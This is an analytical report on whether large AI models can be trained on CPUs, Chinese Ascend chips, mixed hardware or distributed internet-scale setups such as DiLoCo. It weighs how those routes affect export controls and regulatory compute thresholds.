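BOLT2.5B took fewer operations because most of its units were inactive. If it was as good as the dense model, each CPU did the equivalent of about 35 trillion dense operations per second. That is a respectable speed for a CPU, but one H100 running at 400 trillion operations per second would train the dense model in 17 days, slightly faster than the ten CPUs trained BOLT2.5B.

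The model's quality is also uncertain. ThirdAI said it performed about as well as GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, in preliminary tests. Training to the EU threshold would take about 17,000 times as much computation as the dense version of BOLT2.5B. *How ThirdAI uses Ray for Parallel Training of Billion-Parameter Neural Networks* (Lakshman, Pranav and colleagues, 2023) describes how to spread BOLT over many CPU machines, and ThirdAI's main code repository, *Universe*, is now public. No leading AI developer has reported using the method for its models.

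### Language models on CPU supercomputers

Researchers with access to a large enough supercomputer can train an ordinary dense model on CPUs without SLIDE. A group of Japanese universities, companies and research institutes trained Fugaku-LLM this way and released it in May 2024. They used 13,824 of Fugaku's 158,976 CPUs to train a model with 13 billion parameters on 380 billion tokens. By the usual formula, that took 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is fifty times as much as the dense version of BOLT2.5B but about a 340th of the EU threshold, and a hundred H100s could do the same training in nine days.

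Researchers in China have shown that a CPU-based machine can work much faster. In 2022 a team led by Tsinghua University published a speed test of BaGuaLu, a training system for the country's newest Sunway supercomputer, which uses no imported AI chips. On 96,000 processors, BaGuaLu ran a mixture-of-experts model with 14.5 trillion parameters at slightly more than 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, the machine could perform all the training operations for DeepSeek-V3 in 38 days and reach 10^25 operations in 116 days.

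The Sunway test is the best evidence that CPUs could matter for frontier-relevant training, but it was short. The team did not train the model to completion, and keeping 96,000 processors working together for months is much harder than doing so briefly. Sunway's processor is also as much an accelerator as a CPU, since nearly all of its 390 cores are small ones built for arithmetic. Fugaku's processors resemble accelerators too, with wide vector units and high-bandwidth memory.

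### How many CPUs would a large run need?

To perform 10^25 operations in 100 days, a cluster has to average about 1.16 × 10^18 operations per second. The number of chips it needs depends on how many operations per second each one achieves in practice.

| Processor | Trillions of operations per second | Chips needed | Basis for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 400 | 2,900 | 40 percent of peak |
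| Intel Xeon with matrix units | 76 | 15,000 | 40 percent of peak |
| Intel Xeon running BOLT | 35 | 33,000 | BOLT2.5B, counted as if dense |
| Sunway processor | 10.4 | 111,000 | BaGuaLu speed test |
| Server CPU without matrix units | 10 | 116,000 | Assumption |

The H100 figure is realistic, since *Litespark Technical Report* (2025) puts typical GPU utilization during language-model pre-training at 30 to 50 percent. The 10 trillion figure for a CPU without matrix units is generous, because a 64-core Xeon using only vector instructions peaks at about 12 trillion 32-bit operations per second.

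Since 2023, Intel's server CPUs have included matrix units, small circuits that multiply blocks of numbers much as a GPU's tensor cores do. Each CPU core can perform 1,024 operations per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers, so a 64-core chip running at 2.9 billion cycles per second peaks at about 190 trillion operations per second, nearly a fifth of an H100's peak. Reaching 40 percent of the CPU's peak in training would be difficult, because the CPU reads its memory at about a ninth of the H100's speed. Like tensor cores, the matrix units cannot skip individual zeros. Software like SLIDE has to use the slower vector instructions for its scattered calculations, so a CPU can't combine the full benefit of sparsity with its highest speed.

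CPUs do have one clear advantage, which is their memory capacity. Daghaghi and colleagues point out that a single CPU server can have 3 terabytes or more, enough to store all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters at 16 bits each. But at 76 trillion operations per second, one CPU would need about 1,400 years to perform the 3.3 × 10^24 operations in DeepSeek-V3's training.

None of these CPU clusters would be easy to hide, because they would draw so much power. At 700 watts each, 2,900 H100s draw about 2 megawatts. A top server CPU draws about 350 watts, so 15,000 of them would need more than 5 megawatts, and 116,000 would need about 40. Getting enough CPUs is a smaller obstacle, since the Fugaku supercomputer alone has more than 116,000. CPUs would be a greater problem for the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, which sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP. About 1,500 of the faster Xeons could reach that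 limit in 100 days, and inspectors who counted only GPUs and other accelerators would miss them.

### Some CPUs are controlled too

Most CPUs fall far below the American export thresholds, but matrix units have pushed a few above them. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, examined more than 900 AI chip products, including CPUs, under the export rules of 2022 and 2023. It found that three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy processor and Tesla's D1, a chip made for AI training, may need a full license for export to China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon CPUs appeared to fall into the tier that allowed an expedited license.

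The Xeon in the table shows why. CSET calculates a CPU's peak speed by multiplying its operations per core per cycle, number of cores and clock speed. This gives the 64-core chip a peak of 190 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a TPP of about 3,000. A 128-core chip at the same clock speed would have a TPP of about 6,100, above the 4,800 at which the stricter tier begins. Intel has sold 128-core server CPUs since 2024.

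The AI chip rule covers processors based on their performance, but BIS probably did not mean to include CPUs. CSET notes that the agency left CPUs off the rule's list of processors but included them in a separate anti-terrorism control it updated at the same time. Under the January 2026 rule, a Chinese buyer might get a license for a CPU fast enough to be covered, but it might also get one for an H200, which is far better for training.

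American manufacturers could avoid the controls by disabling the matrix units in CPUs for the Chinese market. Intel did something similar with its 2021 Alder Lake chips, disabling a set of vector instructions first through software and later in hardware. A Xeon without matrix units would be legal to export, but a developer would again need about 116,000 of them. Chinese companies could also buy CPUs from domestic designers such as Loongson or Huawei's HiSilicon. CSET warns that controls on CPUs would encourage them to do so, at a cost to Intel, which earned 27 percent of its 2023 revenue in China.

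For now, CPUs help training more by freeing AI chips for it than by training models themselves. Companies that use CPUs for AI mostly run finished models on them, which takes far less computation per token than training. Alibaba Cloud, for example, has advertised Intel's Xeons as an alternative to AI chips for running models. A Chinese company that moves this work to CPUs can use the freed AI chips to train its next model.

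## Can training run on whatever AI chips are at hand?

A Chinese company may free several kinds of AI chip for training, such as Nvidia H800s bought before the United States restricted them in 2023, weaker H20s, and Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Developers have trained very large models entirely on Ascend chips, and Google DeepMind has trained a small model on two kinds of its own chips at once. However, switching away from Nvidia chips slows training. In the best-documented case, an Ascend chip processed about a sixth as much text per second as an H800. Portable software lets a developer use more kinds of chip, but it doesn't increase the number that exist.

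### What ties training to one kind of chip

Most developers write training programs in a framework such as PyTorch, which runs on many kinds of hardware. When the program multiplies two matrices, the framework runs a kernel, a small routine written for one family of chips. Programmers write kernels in CUDA for Nvidia's chips, ROCm for AMD's and CANN for Huawei's, but the developer's own code doesn't need to mention any of them.

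Portable code will run on a new chip, but perhaps slowly. PyTorch reports that better kernels made DeepSeek-V3's design train 2.77 times as fast on AMD's MI325X, in a framework that was already portable. Large companies have spent years on such tuning for Nvidia's chips. Meta now runs a mix of Nvidia chips, AMD chips and its own MTIA accelerators to cut costs and avoid depending on one supplier. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this effort with a long history of Nvidia-specific engineering.

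AI may shorten the work of adapting training software to new chips. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 439*, describes KernelEvolve, a Meta system in which AI agents adapt kernels to new chips in place of human programmers. *ForgeTrain* (2026) uses AI to develop whole training engines for both the H100 and Ascend. Its Ascend models had 130 million and 1 billion parameters, so training them avoided most of the problems of coordinating thousands of chips.

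Number formats also tie training to particular chips. An H100 or H800 multiplies 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the multiplications in training V3. Huawei's Ascend 910B has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so a developer who moves to it loses that speedup. Huawei's researchers have published their own 8-bit format, HiFloat8, which Clark (2024) sees as part of a Chinese effort to invent every layer of the technology. Each format rounds numbers differently, so a developer who switches has to check again that rounding errors do not disrupt training.

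Memory sets the minimum number of chips needed to train a model. In a common setup, each parameter takes 16 bytes, including its gradient and the optimizer's running values. In *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, Wojdyla (2026) calculates that a model with 535 billion parameters needs almost 8 terabytes. One Nvidia B200 has less than 0.2 terabytes, so the model has to be spread over more than 40 chips. It would take more than 130 chips with 64 gigabytes each, like the Ascend 910B.

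Those chips then have to exchange data constantly, and the speed of that exchange limits how the developer can divide the model. Argonne National Laboratory's *pretraining llms* (2026), a set of course slides, ranks the options by difficulty. The easiest is to give each group of chips a full copy of the model and different text to train on. Splitting individual matrices across chips is much harder because the chips must combine their results inside every layer, so the slides recommend keeping those exchanges within one server. A division that works well on Nvidia's links may leave another maker's chips waiting for data.

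Each of these ties can be broken. Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues (2025), from the AI company Zyphra, IBM and AMD, pre-trained a mixture-of-experts model using only AMD chips and AMD networking, which they describe as the first large-scale study of its kind. But switching from Nvidia to AMD does not avoid the export rules, because AMD's MI300X has a total processing performance of about 20,900, more than four times the threshold for the stricter tier. For a company that cannot get a license, the useful alternatives are chips made in China.

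### Training on Huawei's chips

Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) gives the most detailed published account of a large training run on Chinese chips. The model has 718 billion parameters and uses about 39 billion of them for each token, so it is close to DeepSeek-V3 in size. Huawei trained it on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips and says it performs about as well as DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on V3.

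Huawei designed the model to suit its Ascend chips. Its engineers built a simulator, checked it against real runs, and used it to compare around 10,000 possible designs. The simulator's predicted times were about 10 percent too short. Ascend chips have a lot of arithmetic power relative to the speed of their memory and links, so wide layers, which do more arithmetic for each byte moved, did better in the simulations.

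The engineers also worked to reduce the time chips spent waiting. They separated traffic between servers from traffic within them, stored some intermediate results in the host computer's memory until the chips needed them, and moved experts between chips as demand for them changed. Utilization, the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic, rose from 18.9 percent on about 4,000 chips to 30 percent on 6,000, so each chip did about 60 percent more work.

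Thirty percent of peak is respectable for a model of this kind. Wojdyla reports 21.5 percent for the 535-billion-parameter model on one of Nvidia's most tightly connected systems. But 30 percent of an Ascend's peak is not much. Huawei gives its speed in tokens per second, so it can be compared directly with DeepSeek's run.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Pangu Ultra MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | About 6,000 Ascends |
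| Tokens per second, whole cluster | 3.2 million | 1.46 million |
| Tokens per second, each chip | 1,540 | 240 |
| Days to process 14.8 trillion tokens | 54 | 117 |

Huawei's cluster would take twice as long as DeepSeek's, even with three times as many chips. Most of the gap comes from the chips, since the 910B's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is little more than a third of the H800's. DeepSeek's use of 8-bit arithmetic widened the gap. Differences in setup, such as the length of the training texts, may explain some of the rest.

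By the usual formula, each Ascend performed about 57 trillion useful operations per second. A developer would need about 20,000 of them to reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, compared with 2,900 H100s. (The 15,000 Xeons estimated earlier look better only because that figure assumes 40 percent of peak speed, while the Ascend figure comes from a real run.)

### Which 2026 models did Chinese chips train?

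Announcements about "domestic computing" often confuse training with inference, which means running a finished model. Inference is much easier to move to a new chip because it involves no gradients and an operator can divide users' requests among many small, independent groups of chips. In pre-training, thousands of chips work on one model for weeks, and a single slow or broken chip can hold up the rest. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, June 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were struggling with training.

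The clearest case of pre-training since Pangu is Xing4, from the state-owned operator China Telecom. According to *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), the company pre-trained a version with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards using Huawei's MindSpore framework. Like Huawei, the company tested designs with fewer, wider layers to suit the chip.

The 910C combines two 910B-type processors. If each card works twice as fast as the chips in Huawei's run, China Telecom's cluster could perform 10^25 operations in about four months. Training Xing4 probably took far fewer. With only 17 billion active parameters, it would have to process 98 trillion tokens to reach that total, more than six times as many as DeepSeek-V3 did.

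Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained a larger model called LongCat-2.0. Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, puts it at 1.6 trillion parameters, on par with DeepSeek's latest flagship. Udinmwen (2026), in *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks*, says that Meituan trained it on Huawei chips and used no Nvidia hardware. This is good evidence that a Chinese cluster can hold and train a model of that size, but weaker evidence about how much computation the training used.

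Other claims cover only part of training. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, cites the Shenzhen government's claim that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs adjusted all the model's parameters in post-training. Post-training is the later phase that teaches a pre-trained model to follow instructions and solve problems. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) also describes post-training DeepSeek-V4 models on Ascend chips. Both teams started from a model DeepSeek had already pre-trained, so they did not have to do the largest part of the computation.

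The Chinese company iFlytek says its 293-billion-parameter model, Spark-X2.6, uses "fully domestic computing infrastructure", and its chairman says it solved an efficiency problem in training on domestic chips. Zhang (2026), in *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model*, mentions a 10,000-card cluster, but that cluster is for inference, so its size doesn't show how many chips trained the model.

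Pre-training works on clusters of thousands of Chinese chips, and at least three companies have done it, but it is not yet routine. Shen (2026) writes in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that a growing number of Chinese labs are "experimenting" with moving the earlier phases of training onto domestic chips.

### Mixing different chips in one run

All these runs used a single kind of chip. In ordinary training, every chip has to finish a step before any can start the next, so a mixed cluster runs at the speed of its slowest chips. A developer can give the slower chips less work, but has to rebalance it as speeds change and machines fail.

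Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) divides the chips into groups that don't have to wait for one another. Each group trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates only through a central program running on CPUs. The program can combine updates as soon as one group has sent its own, with a short grace period for others that are nearly ready. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more text, especially if they did so in fewer steps.

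The team tested this on eight groups of Google's TPUs. Four groups used the v5p and four used another generation, listed as the v6e in the results table but the v5e in the text. The slowest group was 18 percent slower than the fastest, and the team added artificial speed differences of another 10 percent. They trained a dense model with 2 billion parameters on 26 billion tokens under three rules for combining updates.

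| | Wait for all eight groups | Wait for one group | Wait for one, plus a grace period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chip time spent on useful work | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Average score on text tests | 54.4 | 51.4 | 55.3 |
| Average score on image tests | 37.6 | 25.7 | 37.0 |

Waiting for only one group kept every chip busy but made the model worse, especially at handling images. The grace period recovered nearly all of the loss, but the model still scored only 12.2 on MMMU, a difficult test of questions about images, compared with 19.3 under full synchronization.

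The experiment was small, taking about 3 × 10^20 operations, or a 30,000th of the EU threshold. The baseline also used mixed chips, so the result shows that a mixed cluster doesn't have to wait for its slowest chips, but not that it trains as good a model as a uniform cluster would. The two kinds of TPU also come from one company and share its software. Someone combining H20s with Ascends would have to tune two sets of kernels, though the two groups of chips would exchange only parameters, which either chip can read.

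The team tested other parts of the method on larger models, but without mixing types of chip. Models with up to 9 billion parameters scored about as well when trained on eight separate groups of chips as when trained conventionally. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the eight groups spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a conventional cluster that could continue with fewer chips. The average text scores were almost identical.

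Another experiment came closer to training on whatever chips are at hand. It started with four groups of machines and added others for part of the run, as if borrowing machines that were idle at night. When one extra group joined and left, Decoupled DiLoCo finished 10 percent sooner, while conventional training took 7 percent longer because adding machines interrupted the work. With twelve extra groups, Decoupled DiLoCo finished 38 percent sooner and conventional training 20 percent sooner. Google DeepMind (2026) presents Decoupled DiLoCo as a way to use spare capacity "wherever it sits" and to mix older chips with newer ones.

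In November 2026, the company Core Automation trained a mixture-of-experts model with roughly 32 billion parameters on two clusters that had different hardware and were about 9,000 miles apart. A signal in optical fiber takes at least 70 milliseconds to travel that far, so chips at the two sites could not have exchanged results within every layer the way chips in one server do.

Memory limits how small a group of chips can be, because every group in Decoupled DiLoCo holds a complete copy of the model. For a model the size of Pangu Ultra, that takes about 11.5 terabytes, or at least 180 of Huawei's 64-gigabyte chips in each group, with fast links between them. A few dozen leftover chips could form their own group to help train a small model, but not a very large one.

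### How many chips can China make?

If Chinese chips can train large models, the next limit is the number of chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026.

A 910C's rated speed is about four-fifths of an H100's, so the year's output of 600,000 would equal about 470,000 H100s. The training results suggest a lower number. If a 910C processes twice as many tokens per second as the chips in Huawei's 2025 run, it does about a third of the work of an H800, and the year's output would equal about 190,000 H100s. Better software and 8-bit arithmetic on newer Ascends should narrow the difference.

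Even the lower figure is large compared with a single training run. At the same assumed speed, reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 operations in 100 days would take about 10,000 910Cs, less than 2 percent of the output planned for 2026. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 in the same time would take about 100,000, or a sixth of that output. Domestic production on that scale could therefore support several runs at the EU threshold but very few at the American one, because developers also need chips for experiments and for serving users.

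Chinese AI developers are already short of computing power. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Yan Junjie, founder of the Chinese AI company MiniMax, gave its new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and said that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it. American developers have a far larger supply. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, forecast in December 2025 that Huawei's 2026 output would provide about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

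Chipmaking equipment is one reason for the gap. ASML has never been allowed to sell China its most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Ascend processors, has to print the finest features in several passes on older machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

High-bandwidth memory may be the tighter limit. Each 910C needs eight stacks of it, and the United States restricted sales to China in December 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, China's leading memory maker, could produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. That is enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, or at most half of Huawei's reported plan. Huawei could cover some of the shortfall with foreign memory it stockpiled before the restrictions. In September 2025 it also announced its own high-bandwidth memory for its next Ascend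 chips.

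## How does training across distant machines work, and what does it cost?

A developer that can't get enough chips in one place may be able to combine chips in several places. But links between cities carry far less data than links inside a data center, and ordinary training sends an update as large as the model at every step. Methods developed since 2023 can cut this traffic several hundredfold, but they need more computation to reach the same quality. In standard tests, training with eight copies of the model took about 1.5 times the compute, and newer tests suggest it takes several times the compute with 64. The largest published test used 128 copies, so the extra compute needed for thousands is a guess.

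Training is distributed when one developer links its own data centers, and decentralized when many owners pool machines over the internet. Both use the same methods.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In data parallelism, the usual arrangement, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, called a replica. At every step, each replica processes different text and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change every parameter to reduce the loss. The replicas average their gradients and all make the same change, so they stay identical. The gradient has one entry per parameter, so it is as large as the model.

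Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculates what this would mean for a model like DeepSeek-V3 on home internet connections. A typical home connection can upload about 60 million bits per second (60 Mbps). With 32 bits per parameter, and a factor of 2 for sending and receiving, one update takes

2 × (671 × 10^9) × 32 ÷ (60 × 10^6) ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

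DeepSeek used batches of 63 million tokens, so its 14.8 trillion tokens required about 235,000 updates. At eight days per update, communication alone would take about 5,000 years. Keeping each update under ten minutes would limit the model to about 600 million parameters.

### Local SGD and DiLoCo

The simplest remedy is to communicate less often. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training method, adjusts parameters after each small batch of data. In local SGD, each replica takes many such steps on its own before the replicas average their parameters. Averaging every H steps instead of after every step cuts traffic by a factor of H. The idea dates back at least to the 1990s, and researchers later reinvented it to train models on phones without collecting the users' data.

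The drawback is that the replicas drift apart between exchanges, so their average may be worse than the model that constant communication would have produced. DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, reduces this problem by treating the averaged change as a gradient in its own right. Each round has four steps:

1. Every replica starts from the same parameters, θ, and takes H "inner" steps on its own text, ending at θ_m.
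2. It calculates how far it has moved, Δ_m = θ − θ_m.
3. The replicas exchange these differences and average them to get Δ.
4. They all take the same "outer" step from θ, using a running total v of past changes:

v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

Here η sets the size of the outer step, and μ, often 0.9, sets how much past rounds count. Setting η = 1 and μ = 0 gives the plain averaging used in local SGD. The running total, known as momentum, amplifies changes that recur from round to round and dampens those that keep reversing.

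Douillard and colleagues found only a small loss of performance with up to 500 inner steps. In Epoch AI's example, 500 inner steps would cut the number of exchanges from 235,000 to 470 and the communication time from 5,000 years to about 11.

Faster connections make the method much more practical. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, with each step taking 20 seconds. Ordinary training needed a link of 324 gigabits per second between sites to spend at least half its time computing. DiLoCo with 300 inner steps needed 1.7 gigabits per second, which a business can buy but few homes have.

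### Sending smaller updates

A developer can also shrink each update, for example by quantization, which rounds the numbers so that they take fewer bits. Rounding from 32 bits to 8 cuts the traffic to a quarter, and rounding to 4 cuts it to an eighth. Researchers have tried rounding to a single bit, but Epoch AI notes that nobody has shown this to work at scale.

The other way is to send only the largest changes. On its own, this loses information, because a parameter that needs many small changes in the same direction might never have any of them sent. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) tested two rules that permanently discard part of each update, and the model's loss rose as they discarded more.

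Error feedback solves this by saving what the replica leaves out. The replica keeps a list e, with one entry per parameter, and in each round it does the following:

1. It adds the new changes to the saved ones: e ← βe + Δ_m, where β is at most 1 and lets old entries fade.
2. It sends the largest entries of e.
3. It sets those entries to zero and keeps the rest for the next round.

Suppose β is 1, a parameter changes by 0.3 in every round, and the replica sends only entries above 1. The replica sends nothing for three rounds, then sends the full accumulated change of 1.2 in the fourth.

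In *SPICE*, Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues (2026) sent only the 128 largest entries in each 4,096-entry block of an update, or about 3 percent. Each entry also needs a 12-bit address for its place in the block. If the entries themselves take 4 bits, an update averages half a bit per parameter instead of 32. In Epoch AI's example, two replicas that combined this with 500 inner steps would spend about two months communicating instead of 5,000 years. With more replicas, each has to download more, because the replicas select different parameters.

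Two months is short enough for a real training run, but each of these savings can make the model worse. Epoch AI is optimistic about combining such methods but notes that many are untested at scale or together.

### Training while the updates travel

In plain DiLoCo, the chips sit idle during each exchange. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, was trained over the internet in cycles of about 38 minutes of computing and 7 minutes of synchronization, so its chips were idle about 16 percent of the time.

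Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version of the method, removes most of the waiting. It divides the parameters into fragments and synchronizes them at different times, which spreads the traffic evenly. A replica sends one fragment, continues training, and merges the result when it arrives a few steps later. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, the Google system that also mixed two kinds of chip, used 24 fragments. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a schedule in which each fragment is synchronized every 24 steps and its result returns two steps later. Such short delays hardly affect the model's quality.

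Overlapping communication with computing hides all of the communication time only if the computing takes longer, which is harder to achieve with larger models. A model with twice as many parameters has updates twice as large. Its developer would also use a larger cluster, which finishes the inner steps sooner and leaves less time to send the updates. Given both effects, Epoch AI estimates that perfect overlap would have let the INTELLECT-1 machines' connections support a model about 2.7 times as large, rather than the five times that the ratio of 38 minutes to 7 might suggest.

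### Splitting the model between machines

Every DiLoCo replica has to hold the whole model, so a person with a single gaming card cannot help train a large model, however good the connection is. Model parallelism removes this limit by giving each machine only part of the model. In its most common form, pipeline parallelism, the first machine holds the first few layers and passes its activations to the machine with the next few. After the last layer, gradients travel back along the chain. SWARM, a 2023 system by Max Ryabinin and colleagues, does this over ordinary connections and reroutes work if a machine slows down or disconnects.

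With pipelines, slow links hurt larger models less, which is the opposite of what happens with DiLoCo. A machine sends d numbers per token, where d is the width of a layer's activations, but its computation per token grows with d² because its weight matrices have about d × d entries. Doubling the width doubles the traffic and quadruples the computation, which leaves twice as long to send each number.

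The traffic is still heavy. DeepSeek-V3's activations are 7,168 numbers wide, with 16 bits per number. A machine in the middle of a chain therefore uploads about 230,000 bits per token, half for activations and half for gradients. At 60 Mbps, it could process about 260 tokens per second, so a single chain would take 1,800 years to train on 14.8 trillion tokens.

Pluralis Research reduces this traffic with a design called Protocol Models. The design confines each layer's activations to a small subspace, so a short list of coordinates is enough to reconstruct them. According to Epoch AI, this makes the activations up to 100 times smaller, and Pluralis has used it to train a model with 8 billion parameters. The same compression would cut 1,800 years to 18, and 60 chains working in parallel could finish in under four months. But those chains would be replicas, so they would have to synchronize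 by a method like DiLoCo and accept the loss of quality it causes.

Mixture-of-experts models can also have layers too large for a single gaming card. A typical layer of DeepSeek-V3 needs about 180 gigabytes in training, several times the memory of any such card. Volunteers would have to split single layers between them, for example by holding different experts. Researchers have tried this on much smaller models.

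### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

These obstacles mostly affect pre-training. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use to teach pre-trained models to reason, the model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the training software makes the better attempts more likely. Generating attempts requires no gradients, so machines that do only this don't need to exchange updates. They download the current model and send back text.

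Attempts take far less traffic to send than gradients. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up roughly 40 kilobytes, while a 16-bit gradient for a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes. The machines must also download each new version of the model, which would take more than two hours at 60 Mbps. But reinforcement learning tolerates delay, and Epoch AI reports that machines often generate attempts with a version two to five updates old.

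Generating attempts is also a large share of the work. A model produces one token at a time and has to read its parameters from memory for each one, so generation takes more chip time than calculating the gradients, even though it involves fewer operations. In INTELLECT-2, which used more than 800 machines, the developers discarded groups in which every attempt received the same score, since those groups can't be used to learn which attempts are better. That increased generation's share further, and the scattered machines supplied four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model.

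Reinforcement learning does not replace pre-training. INTELLECT-2 started from a 32-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained.

### The price in extra computation

Charles and colleagues measured DiLoCo's effect on loss most systematically. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using one to eight replicas and synchronizing every 30 steps. At 2.4 billion parameters, ordinary training ended with a loss of 2.326, while DiLoCo with eight replicas ended with 2.351, about 1 percent higher.

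A 1 percent difference is more expensive than it sounds, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. One of the formulas that Charles and colleagues fitted to their results is

L = 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and M the number of replicas. To cancel the effect of extra replicas, N has to grow in proportion to M^0.118. The team used 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of N, and the compute needed for a given loss grows with M^0.236. For eight replicas, that is a factor of 1.6.

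Epoch AI reads the same results as a factor of 1.5 and extends it to 10,000 nodes. If every eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the compute by 1.5, the exponent is ln 1.5 ÷ ln 8, or 0.195, and

10,000^0.195 ≈ 6

The fitted formula's exponent of 0.236 gives about 9. A disagreement that is small at eight replicas becomes large at 10,000.

Both figures extrapolate far beyond the data. Ten thousand replicas is 1,250 times the largest number in the study, and Charles and colleagues found that other formulas predicted their held-out results better than this one. The small share of data per replica would also be a practical problem. If 10,000 replicas shared DeepSeek's batch of 63 million tokens, each would get only 6,300 tokens per step, the length of a long article.

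The extra compute needed also depends on the size of the model. Converted to compute, the measured losses imply that eight replicas need about 1.9 times as much as ordinary training at 90 million parameters, but only 1.25 times as much at 2.4 billion. In the team's larger tests, four replicas still had a loss 0.3 percent higher than ordinary training at 10 billion parameters, although separate formulas for each number of replicas implied that four would overtake it at around 4 billion. Two replicas did slightly better than ordinary training.

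Google's later experiments with eight replicas are consistent with a small penalty. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training. But benchmark scores are too noisy to rule out a compute penalty of 20 or 30 percent.

### What the 2026 experiments change

Horoi and colleagues tested many more replicas and found that the extra compute plain DiLoCo needs rises much faster than Epoch AI extrapolated. With 64 replicas, a 512-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.863. Ordinary training reached nearly the same loss, 2.881, with a 178-million-parameter model and about an eighth of the compute.

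The team also proposed an improved method, IsoLoCo. In plain DiLoCo, a few directions of change can dominate the averaged update. IsoLoCo splits the update to each weight matrix into independent directions and gives them all the same strength before the outer step. For the 512-million-parameter models, the table shows the compute used as a multiple of what ordinary training would need to reach the same loss. These figures are rough because they assume a power law through the two ordinary runs.

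| Replicas | Epoch AI's extrapolation | DiLoCo, measured | IsoLoCo, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 7 | 2.1 |

By this measure, IsoLoCo can use up to 16 replicas without a penalty. But a competitor with a single data center can also use IsoLoCo, which beats ordinary training even with one replica. Compared with that stronger baseline, the penalty for using 64 replicas is a factor of about 3.

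The penalty grows with the number of replicas partly because they share a fixed batch, so each processes less text per step. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) shows in a simplified setting that dividing the same batch among more replicas makes training noisier. In the 64-replica test, each replica processed only about 33,000 tokens per step. The largest models use much bigger batches, so they might tolerate 64 replicas better, but Horoi and colleagues tested no models above 1 billion parameters.

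These tests also synchronized every 30 steps, which is too often for slow connections. When Horoi and colleagues extended the interval to 240 steps with eight replicas, the DiLoCo penalty for their smallest model rose from a factor of about 1.7 to 2.8, and IsoLoCo lost most of its advantage. It is unclear whether long intervals harm larger models less. Charles and colleagues found that they do, but *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that exchanging updates every 1,000 steps did little harm at 160 million parameters and noticeable harm at 600 million and 1.5 billion. The smallest of those models was trained on a different dataset, which may explain part of the contrast.

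When all replicas exchange parameters with one another, they all have to wait for the slowest connection. In "gossip" methods, each replica instead exchanges parameters with a few others, chosen at random in every round. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026) combined gossip with DiLoCo's inner and outer steps. With two partners per round, a 551-million-parameter model matched DiLoCo's loss of 2.64 on eight replicas, but had a higher loss on 16 (2.72 against 2.67). A replica with a poor connection can take fewer inner steps so that the others don't have to wait.

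SPICE, published in November 2026, adds error feedback and sends only the largest changes to each partner. It appears to nearly eliminate the penalty for adding replicas. A 134-million-parameter model ended at a loss of 3.19 with eight simulated replicas and 3.23 with 128, compared with 3.17 for ordinary training. The result for 128 replicas corresponds to needing roughly 1.3 times the compute of ordinary training, far less than DiLoCo needed in any comparable test.

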